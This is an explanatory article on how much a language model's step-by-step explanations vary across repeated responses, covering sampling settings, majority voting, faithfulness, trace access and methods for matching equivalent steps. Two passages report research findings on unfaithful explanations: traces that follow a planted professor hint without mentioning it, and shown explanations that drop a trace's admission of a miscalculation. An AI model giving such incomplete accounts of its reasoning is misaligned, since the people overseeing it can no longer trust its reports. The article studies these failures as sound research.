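# Stability of step-by-step explanations across repeated responses from a language model

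## Why does a model explain the same answer differently each time?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When asked a question, it often writes a step-by-step explanation before stating its answer. If you ask the same model the same question a hundred times, the explanations will differ in their wording, in the order of their steps and sometimes in their whole method, even when the answer is always the same. The stability of these explanations is the degree to which their content recurs across responses. Stability matters because people usually read only one explanation when they check a model's work or look for signs of misbehaviour.

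A *response* is one complete output of a model to a *prompt*, the text that the user supplies. It consists of step-by-step text, which researchers call a chain of thought or a *trace*, followed by a final answer. A *step* is a part of a trace that makes one claim or one move, usually a sentence. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) divides traces into sentences because they are more coherent than single words and less likely than paragraphs to combine several steps. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write a long trace before it answers. The model in that study, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, wrote an average of 144 sentences for each hard mathematics problem.

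### An example: counting binary digits

One of those problems is small enough to follow in full. How many binary digits does the base-16 number 66666 have?

In base 16 each place is worth sixteen times the place to its right, and in binary, which has only the digits 0 and 1, each place is worth twice the place to its right. Since 16 is 2⁴, every base-16 digit corresponds to exactly four binary digits, or bits. The digit 6 becomes 0110. Five sixes therefore become

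0110 0110 0110 0110 0110

which fills 20 places. But the first of these is a zero, and nobody counts leading zeros (the decimal number 045 has two digits), so the answer is 19.

The other method converts the number to decimal. The five sixes are worth 393,216 + 24,576 + 1,536 + 96 + 6, or 419,430. The smallest number with 19 bits is 2¹⁸, or 262,144, and the smallest with 20 bits is 2¹⁹, or 524,288. Because 419,430 lies between them, it has 19 bits.

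It is also tempting to multiply five digits by four bits and get 20, which is wrong. The model does this within the first dozen sentences of the trace that Bogdan and colleagues print. It then switches to the decimal route, gets 19, identifies the discrepancy and repeats the arithmetic. Only after more than sixty sentences does it give leading zeros as a possible explanation. The researchers had deliberately picked problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, so it was far from reliable here.

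*Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (2026) prints another trace for the same question, in which a much smaller model of the same family briefly misreads the number as base 6 before returning to base 16. Across many responses the two routes dominate, and single traces often switch back and forth between them, as *Global CoT Analysis* found.

### Drawing one token at a time

The variety comes from the way the text gets written. A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the lengthened text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of these single draws:

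P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ the second and so on, and the upright bar means "given".

Two settings control how widely the draw ranges. The first is *temperature*. The model gives each token x a raw score u(x), and the software turns the scores into probabilities by the rule

P(x) = exp(u(x)/T) / Σ exp(u(y)/T)

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens y. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the tokens that were already likely. As T approaches 0 the top token takes everything, and the draw stops being random.

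The second setting is *top-p*, also called nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced. The software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the others, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. It does this because tens of thousands of very improbable tokens together create a considerable chance of drawing something absurd. With the language models of 2019, drawing from the full distribution produced gibberish, while searching for the most probable text produced endless repetition.

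Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 changes these to about 73, 23 and 4. A top-p of 0.95 then removes the third token, because the first two already total more than 95 per cent, and their probabilities rise to about 76 and 24. At these settings, which Bogdan and colleagues used throughout, the model still picks the second token about one time in four.

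How much this matters depends on the place in the text. Holtzman and colleagues distinguish peaked distributions, where one or a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, from flat ones, where dozens or hundreds of tokens would do. One would expect a peaked distribution after "6 × 16 =", while far more tokens could start a new sentence. Bogdan and colleagues had their model rewrite the sentence that proved to matter most for the answer, where the printed trace turns to decimal. Five of the alternatives it produced all differed. One proposed converting to decimal first, and that response reached the right answer. Another began with the first digit, "which in binary is 0110", and reached a wrong answer even though the leading zero was visible in that text.

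A small difference of this kind can grow because every token becomes part of the input for all later tokens, so two responses that differ by one word continue from different texts. For example, once a trace contains the words "convert to decimal", powers of 16 become likely in the next lines and mentions of leading zeros become less likely.

The growth is easiest to see at temperature 0, where there should be no randomness. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes 1,000 runs of a large Qwen model at this setting on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", which produced 80 different texts. All the runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 runs can account for at most 8 of the 80 texts, so the other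 992 must have diverged many more times later.

The cause was rounding. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of addition can slightly change the total, and on a shared server that order depends on how many requests the machine is handling together. If two tokens are almost tied, this change is enough to alter which one the model picks. When the company's engineers installed routines that always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts came out the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the effect is especially strong in reasoning models, where rounding differences in early tokens grow into different traces and can change the accuracy.

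Temperature 0 does not guarantee a repeatable explanation, and some commercial models don't let users set it. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports that Claude 5 Sonnet silently ignores any temperature or top-p a user sends. According to an error message quoted in *GPT-5 models*, a post on OpenAI's forum, GPT-5 accepts only the default temperature of 1.

### A distribution over traces

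The probability of a complete trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A prompt therefore defines a probability distribution over traces, and each response is a single draw from it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that, for this reason, studying a single trace is inadequate for understanding why a model answered as it did.

The probability of an answer is a sum over the traces that might come before it:

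P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(trace | prompt) × P(answer | trace, prompt)

The chance that the model gives this answer is a sum over every possible trace. Each term is the chance that the model writes that trace multiplied by the chance that it gives this answer after writing it.

Nobody can compute the sum in full because there are too many possible traces. Responses in the study by Bogdan and colleagues averaged about 4,200 tokens, and two plausible tokens at only 100 of those positions would already allow 2¹⁰⁰ traces, a 31-digit number. Researchers can instead estimate the sum by sampling many responses and counting the results.

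The formula shows how the answer can stay the same while the explanation changes. In an invented example for the base-16 problem, 30 per cent of traces multiply five by four and stop, 50 per cent take the decimal route and 20 per cent remove the leading zero. The last two groups always end in 19, so the probability of 19 is 0.5 + 0.2, or 70 per cent. If the shares of these two correct routes were swapped, the most common explanation would change, but the probability of 19 would still be 70 per cent.

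The last factor in the formula deserves a closer look. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, use a simpler relative of it to explain why intermediate steps help at all. To get from a fact A to a conclusion C, one can pass through an intermediate B:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A)

Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Encyclopedia pages about countries name the capital, and pages about cities describe the climate, but few pages connect a country directly with its capital's climate. A model that first writes "Paris" can combine two facts it learned separately.

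This version drops A from the factor P(C | B), which is valid only if B contains everything in A that is relevant to C. A trace need not meet that condition, because something in the prompt can affect the answer without passing through the written steps. The prompt therefore has to stay in the last factor of the general formula.

### Counting the answers and throwing away the traces

The first wide use of repeated traces had nothing to do with explanation. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, wanted more correct answers. Their method, self-consistency, shows the model a few worked examples, draws many responses to the same question, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the most frequent one:

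chosen answer = the a for which Σ 1(aᵢ = a) is largest

Here aᵢ is the answer in the i-th response, and 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This is a majority vote. In statistical terms, it marginalises out the traces, which means it estimates the left side of the formula for P(answer | prompt) and ignores the separate terms on the right. The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) credits self-consistency as the first demonstration that marginalising out the traces can substantially improve accuracy.

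With 40 responses per question, Google's PaLM-540B scored 74.4 per cent on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, up from 56.5 per cent with a single response made of the most probable token at each point. One problem is to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bicycle trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. In the single response, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. In one sampled response it computed 60 − 20 − 15, and in another it placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both sampled responses gave the correct answer, 25.

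Wang and colleagues also weighted each vote by the model's probability for that response, adjusted for length. This made almost no difference to accuracy (74.1 per cent) because the probabilities were similar across responses, so they were little help in telling good traces from bad ones. The size of the majority was more informative, since questions on which more responses agreed were more often answered correctly.

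The method assumes that sound reasoning leads to the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes incorrect paths as likely to be diverse and to lead to random errors. The base-16 problem shows where this assumption can fail. The mistake that leads to 20 is not random, because it follows naturally from an incomplete procedure. If more than half of the responses make it, the vote returns 20, and drawing more responses only reinforces the wrong answer.

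Discarding the traces also makes it impossible to notice this. The count is forty 19s whether all forty responses took the decimal route or split evenly between the two routes. An even split is better evidence, since an error in one method would be unlikely to show up in the other. A vote also cannot reveal that a correct answer came with faulty support. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the model was asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. It correctly answered no, but cited slightly inaccurate population figures for the two cities it compared.

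### Stable answer, stable explanation, true explanation

An answer is stable when most responses to a prompt give it. *Answer agreement* measures this stability as the share of responses that give the most common final answer, and it is all that is required for a majority vote.

An explanation is stable when the same steps recur across responses, even if the wording changes. The *recurrence rate* of a step is the share of responses in which it appears. In the invented figures above, the answer was fairly stable but the explanation was not. A step can also be stable when the answer is not. For example, every trace might contain the step "five digits times four bits is 20", but only some might go on to remove the zero.

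An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually led the model to its answer, whether or not the mathematics is correct. If a model wrongly answers 20 because it multiplied five by four, a trace showing that multiplication may still be faithful. An unfaithful trace can contain correct arithmetic but omit the factor that determined the answer.

Macar and colleagues produced traces of that second sort on purpose. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with and without a remark that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. On some questions, the remark clearly made the model choose that option more often, and some traces argued for the option without mentioning the professor. Repeating the question does not by itself expose the omission, because the remark is in the prompt every time, and a hundred traces can agree on every step and all omit it.

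## How should step-by-step explanations be elicited and collected?

A model may write several texts that can count as its explanation: a long trace before the answer, a shorter explanation shown to the user alongside the answer, and another afterwards if the user asks for one. Because a model writes one token at a time, a text can influence only what comes after it, so its position relative to the answer limits what it can be evidence of.

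### Before, with or after the answer

Early language models usually gave steps only when prompted to. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) put a few examples in the prompt, each with a question, a step-by-step solution and an answer, and the model continued in the same style. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues (2022) got steps without examples by adding the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

Worked examples in the prompt are a poor choice for studying stability. If every example converts a number to decimal before counting its digits, many responses to the base-16 question will probably do the same, and the examples would partly explain that step's high recurrence rate. Kojima's phrase, "Let's think step by step," does not suggest a method.

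Both techniques have mostly fallen out of use because models tend to write steps anyway. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." Without it, 58 per cent of the responses contained an explanation. With it, 93 per cent did, and the share of correct answers rose by about 6 percentage points. Asking for an explanation can change the answer being explained, so the answers and explanations should come from the same responses. Leaving out the request and studying only the explanations that appear isn't safe either, because, as Akimitsu points out, those responses are a self-selected group.

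A reasoning model writes its trace, which is ordinary generated text, without being asked. For example, OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models generate a marker that opens an "analysis" channel, and software sends the text after the marker to a separate stream, as the blog post *what is reasoning* describes. Because the trace comes before the answer, it can influence the answer. This makes it the best place to look for evidence of how the model reached its answer, although only an experiment can show whether a particular step made a difference.

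A reasoning model has usually reached an answer in its trace before it writes the explanation shown to the user. That explanation is good evidence of what users read but weaker evidence of what led to the answer. If a model writes no separate trace, the steps it shows before its answer serve as its trace.

When someone asks for an explanation after the model has answered, the model's input already contains the answer. A hundred such explanations of the answer 19 might all mention the leading zero, even if all hundred original responses had converted the number to decimal. The explanations would show that the model can justify its answer, but not how it found it.

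### When the trace and the shown explanation disagree

In *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared traces with the explanations shown after them. They separated each response from eight open models into the trace, the answer reached in the trace, the shown explanation and the final answer. The models were all small by current standards, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

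Sometimes the answer in the trace differed from the answer in the response. This happened with the two smallest models in more than 30 per cent of the cases examined. In other responses the answers matched but the explanations did not. According to one trace, the model's result was missing from the multiple-choice options because of a typo or a miscalculation, but the explanation shown to the user presented option A as correct without mentioning this. All eight models produced this kind of mismatch. The researchers also counted responses that never mentioned a cue in the prompt that had changed the answer, which a later section discusses.

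Yang and colleagues calculated these rates only for questions where a change to the prompt, such as a misleading hint, had changed the answer, so the rates do not show how common mismatches are in ordinary use. Still, the mismatches are a good reason to store the trace and the shown explanation separately and to calculate a recurrence rate for each.

In the same study, when the prompt told Qwen3-8B to solve the problem within a certain number of tokens, the trace shrank from 78 to 33 per cent of the response. Such an instruction might remove a step from the traces but leave it in the shown explanations. Anyone comparing two sets of responses should therefore use identical length instructions for both, or none.

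### Which providers show the trace?

As of late 2026, the largest American providers do not give users the raw traces of their main models. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw trace of a Claude model. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but newer models return an empty field unless the developer requests the summary. The earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full trace, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. OpenAI also withholds the raw traces of its hosted models and offers optional summaries, and Google provides "thought summaries" for its Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models.

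Full traces are available for some models. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes an interface that returns the chain of thought in a separate field from the answer. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that host the gpt-oss models can pass the raw trace to their users.

Summaries can hide variation between traces. Suppose the model converts 66666 straight to decimal in one trace, but in another first answers 20, finds a conflict and then converts. Both summaries might read "converts to decimal and finds 19 digits", making false starts seem rarer than they were. Summaries can also add variation, because the model that writes them may mention the leading zero in one and omit it from another. A reader with only one summary of each trace cannot separate these effects.

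The summarising software also changes. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, someone who is apparently on the company's staff confirms that summaries for the o3 model are sometimes missing, particularly when a request includes tools, and mentions a new summary system for the GPT-5 models. If summaries from two models differ, the cause may therefore be the summariser. Google's interface returns a series of partial summaries when a developer streams the response, and otherwise a single summary at the end.

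Asking the model to repeat its trace in the answer is not a reliable way around this. Anthropic warns that several recent models may refuse such requests, and a copy written after the trace would be another shown explanation. Claude models since version 4.6 also do not accept a response that the user has already begun, so resampling from a chosen prefix is not possible with them.

It is therefore sensible to study traces with a model that returns them in full. With other models, researchers can study the shown explanations or the summaries, as long as they label the results as such. OpenAI and Google do report how many tokens each hidden trace contained. If that number ranges from 800 to 9,000 across repeated responses, the traces differed a good deal, even if the summaries look similar.

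### Collecting the responses

Each request should start a new conversation that contains only the prompt. If someone asks the base-16 question twice in one conversation, the first explanation becomes part of the input for the second, and some of the agreement between them may be copying. Chat applications that remember past conversations are unsuitable for the same reason. Reasoning from earlier turns, which the user cannot see, can have the same effect. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI's models receive it by default, whereas Google's interface treats every request independently.

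The prompt and settings should stay fixed, and the log should contain them exactly:

- the full prompt, including any system instructions
- the model's version and the company that ran it
- temperature, top-p, reasoning effort and the token limit
- the date and time of each request

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model writes before it answers, so it is likely to affect the number of steps. The server does not always use the value in the request. According to DeepSeek's *思考模式*, the newer Chinese version of the company's documentation, a request for "medium" effort runs at "high", so a researcher who compared the two would be comparing responses generated at the same effort. For one model, the server also replaces any top-p below 0.95 with 0.95.

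The log should keep failed and unfinished responses too. A long trace can use up the token limit before the model writes any visible answer, and OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. Discarding responses that hit the limit removes the longest traces from the sample, so steps that occur mainly in long traces, such as noticing an error and starting again, look rarer than they are. Akimitsu lost 198 of 45,600 responses, 133 of them to truncation, and checked that the losses were spread evenly across prompt versions.

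### Temperature 0 is not a way out

If the aim is to describe the explanations that users get, the natural temperature is the one at which they use the model. Repeated runs suggest that setting the temperature to 0 does not yield the model's one true explanation.

In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models and ten strategies for using a model, such as writing one trace, voting over several or searching through alternatives. They ran each set-up 30 times on six collections of tasks, from arithmetic puzzles to writing sonnets. On questions that require several facts, the best strategy beat the next-best in only 77 per cent of paired runs, so a single run of each would rank them in the wrong order almost a quarter of the time.

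Potamitis and colleagues compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 across three strategies and three collections of tasks. The scores were spread about as widely at 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more widely. More reasoning effort did not reduce the spread either. They conclude that random token choice cannot fully explain the spread. They suggest batching, other features of the servers, expert routing and randomness within the strategies as possible causes, but did not test them.

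Setting the temperature to 0 removes only the random draw. Rounding can still change which token gets the highest probability, as it did in the Thinking Machines experiment. Expert routing could add to this variation. Many large models send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, called experts, and if two experts' routing scores are almost tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one processes the token.

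Temperature could still affect explanations despite the result from *ReasonBENCH*, because that study measured scores over whole collections of tasks, and a score can stay the same while individual answers change. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at each of three temperatures, with just a letter as the answer. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the same letter at least nine times out of ten on 79 per cent of the questions at temperature 0.3, but on only 50 per cent at 1.0. Yet the standard deviation of its overall accuracy was just 0.2 percentage points at 0.3 and 0.3 points at 1.0, because changes on different questions largely cancelled out. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B was more stable, giving the same letter at least nine times out of ten on 98 per cent of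 questions at 0.3 and 94 per cent at 1.0.

Individual answers also change at temperature 0. Akimitsu sent every version of every problem five times at this setting, in independent requests, and counted how often the answer changed from one response to the next. It changed 0.6 to 0.7 times per set of five on average. Some of these changes may have come from models that ignore the temperature setting, since all requests went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to the companies that host the models.

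Setting the temperature sometimes has no effect. DeepSeek's interface accepts a temperature in thinking mode but ignores it and returns no error. Anthropic's recent models return an error for any value other than the default, but the error can be lost when requests go through an intermediary, as OpenRouter's guide to Claude 5 Sonnet shows. Researchers can check the setting by sending one prompt 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times at 1. If it works, the responses at temperature 0 should usually share a long identical opening, as the 1,000 texts about Richard Feynman did.

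### Changing the wording of the question

Even a thousand responses to one prompt show only how stable the steps are for that prompt. A step may recur because of a particular word in the question. For example, if the base-16 question included the phrase "without leading zeros", the step that removes the zero would surely become more common. Collecting a second set of responses to reworded versions of the question can reveal this dependence.

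Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025), in *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, varied the order of the worked examples in the prompt, the wording of the problem and its language, using school-level mathematics problems. They tested 12 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, always took the most probable token, and measured agreement between answers. Changing the order of the examples had the least effect, with agreement above 90 per cent for every model. Rewording lowered agreement more, and changing the language lowered it most.

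Answers differ between languages partly because models are less able in some of them. Phi3-7B solved 89 per cent of the problems in English and 5 per cent in Telugu, so its answers could hardly agree. The rewordings have a weakness too, because the models wrote them themselves and were told to make the problem easier to solve. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 94.0 to 89.8 per cent when it saw only its own rewording, but was 93.9 per cent when it saw the original problem as well. Lai and colleagues checked the reworded problems and found that some might have lost information. If a rewording changes the question, a different answer is not a sign of inconsistency, so someone should check by hand that every rewording still has the same answer. The study also does not show how much the steps changed when the answer stayed the same.

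Responses to the original prompt already differ among themselves, and a fair test of rewording has to allow for this. Yang and colleagues do so by comparing pairs of responses:

excess disagreement = max(0, D_between − D_within)

D_within is the share of response pairs with different answers when both responses come from the original prompt. D_between is the same share when one response comes from the original prompt and the other from the changed one. Suppose the original base-16 question yields 19 in 70 per cent of responses and 20 in the rest. Two of these responses differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 per cent, of the time. If a rewording splits the answers evenly between 19 and 20, an original and a reworded response differ 50 per cent of the time, so D_between exceeds D_within by 8 percentage points.

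This measure can miss a large change. If every response to the reworded question gave 19, D_between would be 30 per cent, less than D_within, and the formula would return 0 even though the rewording had removed every wrong answer. Comparing the rates of correct answers directly, 70 per cent against 100, is safer. The recurrence rate of a step can be compared in the same way.

### How many responses are enough?

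If a step has a recurrence rate of p, the chance that it appears in none of n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 20 per cent and five responses, this is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. The table gives these chances.

| Recurrence rate | 5 responses | 10 responses | 20 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% | under 0.1% |
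| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 37% |

Five responses are enough to find most of the steps that appear half the time. Twenty will usually include a given step that appears in 20 per cent of responses, but more than a third of the time they will miss one that appears in 5 per cent. These chances apply to each step separately. If a problem has 40 possible steps that each appear in 20 per cent of responses, ten responses will miss about four of them.

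Measuring a rate takes more responses than finding a step. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At a recurrence rate of 50 per cent, the standard error from 100 responses is √(0.25/100), or 5 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 40 and 60 per cent. Halving the standard error to 2.5 points would take 400 responses.

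Comparing two prompts is harder still, because both rates contain sampling error. With 100 responses to each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points near a rate of 50 per cent, so a gap of less than 14 points could easily be chance. A gap of 5 points would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance only with about 770 responses to each prompt. The sample also shrinks if one looks only at responses with a certain answer. If 10 per cent of 100 responses give the answer 20, only ten explanations remain.

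If a step never appears in n responses, its highest plausible recurrence rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. At that rate, the chance of missing the step in all n responses is 5 per cent. For large n, p is close to 3/n, so a step that never appears in 100 responses could still have a recurrence rate of up to about 3 per cent, or as many as 30,000 appearances if users asked the question a million times. For ten responses, the approximation gives 30 per cent, somewhat above the exact bound of 26 per cent.

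All of these figures assume independent responses, and mixing wordings can break that assumption. Ten responses to each of ten rewordings are equivalent to 100 independent responses only if the wording makes no difference. If the wording alone determines whether a step appears, they provide no more information than ten independent responses, and the standard error at a rate of 50 per cent is about 16 percentage points instead of 5.

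## How can one tell whether two differently worded steps are the same?

Measuring a step's recurrence rate requires a rule for which wordings count as the same step. The usual procedure is to cut each trace into steps, compare the steps, group the ones that match, and count the responses in which each group appears. The choices at each stage can change the result considerably.

### Cutting traces into steps

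Sentences are the most convenient unit because software can find them easily, but one sentence may contain two claims, as in "Each digit takes four bits, so five digits take 20." Suppose 40 of 100 traces contain this sentence and another 40 state only the rule about four bits. Counting by sentence may give two different steps, each with a recurrence rate of 40 per cent. Splitting the sentence at the comma shows that 80 per cent of traces state the rule and 40 per cent do the multiplication.

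The global chain-of-thought project, which collected 1,000 traces per prompt, used a hand-written decision tree to cut text into small chunks, such as one new fact or one algebraic manipulation. The researchers then grouped the chunks and used them to predict from the beginning of a trace how often the model would answer correctly. Whole sentences worked almost as well, so the extra effort may not be worthwhile. Very small chunks are also hard to interpret on their own, since "So that makes 19" could refer to bits or to something else.

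Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, used longer units. Their software starts a new step at words such as "therefore", "however" and "wait", and joins fragments of under 100 characters to the next step. They compared its segmentation of 545 traces on graduate-level science questions with one by GPT-5 Mini. The two agreed on 91.5 per cent of the steps, and nearly all the others were too long. The researchers had also tried several methods based on sentence embeddings, which represent sentences as lists of numbers. These methods gave unstable boundaries, and the embeddings often reflected sentence length and recurring connecting words more than the reasoning.

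Banfi and colleagues point out that there may be no single correct way to divide an explanation into steps, since two adjacent sentences can be separate steps or parts of one calculation. Recurrence rates from studies that used different units are therefore not directly comparable.

### Comparing words

The simplest comparison is word overlap, also called Jaccard similarity:

overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

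Word overlap is the number of distinct words that appear in both steps divided by the number that appear in either. "The number has 20 bits" and "The number has 19 bits" contradict each other but share four of six words, so their overlap is 0.67. "The number has 20 bits" and "Written in base 2, it takes 20 digits" mean the same thing but share only one of twelve words, so their overlap is 0.08. Comparing pairs of neighbouring words (bigrams) makes the measure sensitive to word order, but the contradictory sentences still score higher, at 0.33 against 0.

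Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same pattern in software that checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original. In the test sentences, instructions had an average overlap of about 0.72 with their reversals but only 0.06 with faithful rewrites. Changing one word is often enough to reverse a sentence's meaning, while restating it in fresh language replaces nearly all the words.

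### Comparing embeddings

A sentence embedding model converts a sentence into a list of numbers and is trained to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. The one that Bogdan and colleagues used produces 384 numbers per sentence. The usual way to compare two such lists, a and b, is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in a. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Unlike word overlap, this measure can capture the relation between "bits" and "base-2 digits".

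To find out whether a sentence recurs, Bogdan and colleagues look for the most similar sentence in each response and count it as a match if the two have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The share of responses with a match estimates how often the sentence recurs. They chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between the sentences they had removed from traces and the ones the model wrote in their place. Because the cut-off is a median, half of those pairs fall on each side of it, regardless of how many have the same meaning.

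Choosing the best match also makes a false match more likely in a longer trace. If an unrelated sentence has a 0.5 per cent chance of passing the cut-off, and the chances are independent, a trace of 144 such sentences has a 51 per cent chance of containing at least one false match.

### Why "20 bits" and "19 bits" can look the same

In the trace for the base-16 problem, the model first proposes 20 bits and later calculates 19. "The number has 20 bits" and "The number has 19 bits" contradict each other, but they have the same topic, grammar and unit. Bogdan and colleagues do not report a cosine for these two claims, but measurements on similar pairs suggest it would be high.

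*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence about grant funding with two edited versions. Changing two words without reversing the meaning gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Inserting "not", so that funding might *not* be available, gave 0.98. Frias found a cosine similarity of 0.96 between an instruction to withhold a study drug from certain patients and one to administer it to them.

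The drug example was one of 56 changes that broke the meaning of an instruction. All 56 had cosines of at least 0.83, so the software accepted every one at its cut-off of 0.60 and would have done the same at 0.8. Changed quantities and units were among the hardest to catch. In one set of sentences, versions with these changes scored closer to the original than faithful rewrites did in about 93 per cent of comparisons. The test sets were small and the embedding model was not the one that Bogdan and colleagues used, so the exact figures may not apply to mathematical traces.

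The field's definition of "similar" may partly explain this. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) criticises the usual definition of semantic similarity for relying mainly on topic and ignoring negation. By that definition, two sentences about how many bits a number has are very similar.

Embeddings still contain some information about contradictions. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equally high word overlap, the two best of nine embedding set-ups ranked the paraphrase as more similar 79 to 90 per cent of the time. However, no single cut-off suited pairs with both high and low word overlap, because the best values for the two groups typically differed by about 0.26.

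Training an embedding model specifically to find contradictions helps it distinguish numbers, but can also make it treat compatible numbers as contradictory. The model in *MOLDCAST* (2026) treats numbers as identifiers and ignores their size. It would probably separate 20 bits from 19 bits, but it treats "about 1,200" and "1,250" as no less contradictory than "1,200" and "9,000".

A mistake in matching steps can reverse the conclusion about stability. Suppose the number has 19 bits according to 70 traces and 20 bits according to the other 30. Merging these claims into one step gives it a recurrence rate of 100 per cent, which hides the only point on which the traces differ.

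### Implication, algebra and a model as judge

Another option is to test whether each step implies the other. Models for this task, called natural language inference, estimate the probability that a reader who accepts one sentence would also accept a second. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, turn the two probabilities into a distance between claims c and c′:

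d(c, c′) = 1 − ½ [P(c implies c′) + P(c′ implies c)]

For a good paraphrase, both probabilities should be close to 1 and the distance close to 0. "20 bits" and "19 bits" contradict each other, so both probabilities should be close to 0 and the distance close to 1. Ambiguous cases fall in between. For example, "Every base-16 digit takes four bits" implies "The digit 6 takes four bits", but not the reverse, so their distance is about 0.5. Whether they count as the same step depends on the cut-off.

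Entailment models also make mistakes. When Frias tried one in place of cosine similarity, it ranked faithful rewrites and changes that altered the meaning correctly 83 per cent of the time on one set of sentences, but only 53 per cent of the time, about chance, on a separately written set.

In mathematics, strict logical implication would count too many steps as the same. "66666 in base 16 is 419,430" and "66666 in base 16 has 19 bits" are plainly different steps, but each implies the other because both are necessarily true. Judging whether two steps are the same therefore requires a narrower definition of implication, such as what a reader could accept without further calculation.

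Equations allow a more exact test. Algebra software can show that y = mx + b and mx − y + b = 0 are the same equation. Shukla and colleagues propose running such checks on numerical claims before using the entailment model. The software must compare the content of the equations, not just whether they are true, because unrelated equations such as 2¹⁸ = 262,144 and 6 × 16 = 96 both reduce to 0 = 0. It cannot process a step without a formula, such as "leading zeros don't count".

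A small model can also learn to detect equivalent steps directly. *EquivPruner* (2025) introduced MathEquiv, a collection of mathematical statements for training and testing such models. When a program explores many possible next steps, it can use the model to drop equivalent ones and save computation.

The most flexible option is to ask a large language model, which can read both steps in context and follow instructions about which differences to ignore. However, the number of comparisons is a problem, since 100 traces of 144 sentences each contain about 104 million pairs of sentences. The global chain-of-thought project therefore used embeddings for the clear cases and sent only borderline groups to GPT-4o mini.

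A judge also needs testing on the specific question it will answer. Banfi and colleagues had a small Llama model label the relations between steps, including whether one repeated another. Its labels matched the majority view of three annotators (two people and a Claude model) on 85 per cent of 95 pairs. But the annotators marked only two of those pairs as repetitions, so the result is very little evidence of how well the model recognises the same step in different words.

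### From matching pairs to groups

Even good comparisons of pairs can produce bad groups. Consider three sentences, with invented cosine similarities:

- A: "Five digits at four bits each give 20 bits."
- B: "That gives 20 bits, minus the leading zero."
- C: "Minus the leading zero, that is 19 bits."

Sentences A and B have a similarity of 0.85, B and C 0.80, and A and C only 0.55. With a cut-off of 0.75, A matches B and B matches C. If matching steps are always put in the same group, all three sentences end up together, even though A and C give different answers. Longer chains of matches can put unrelated steps in the same group.

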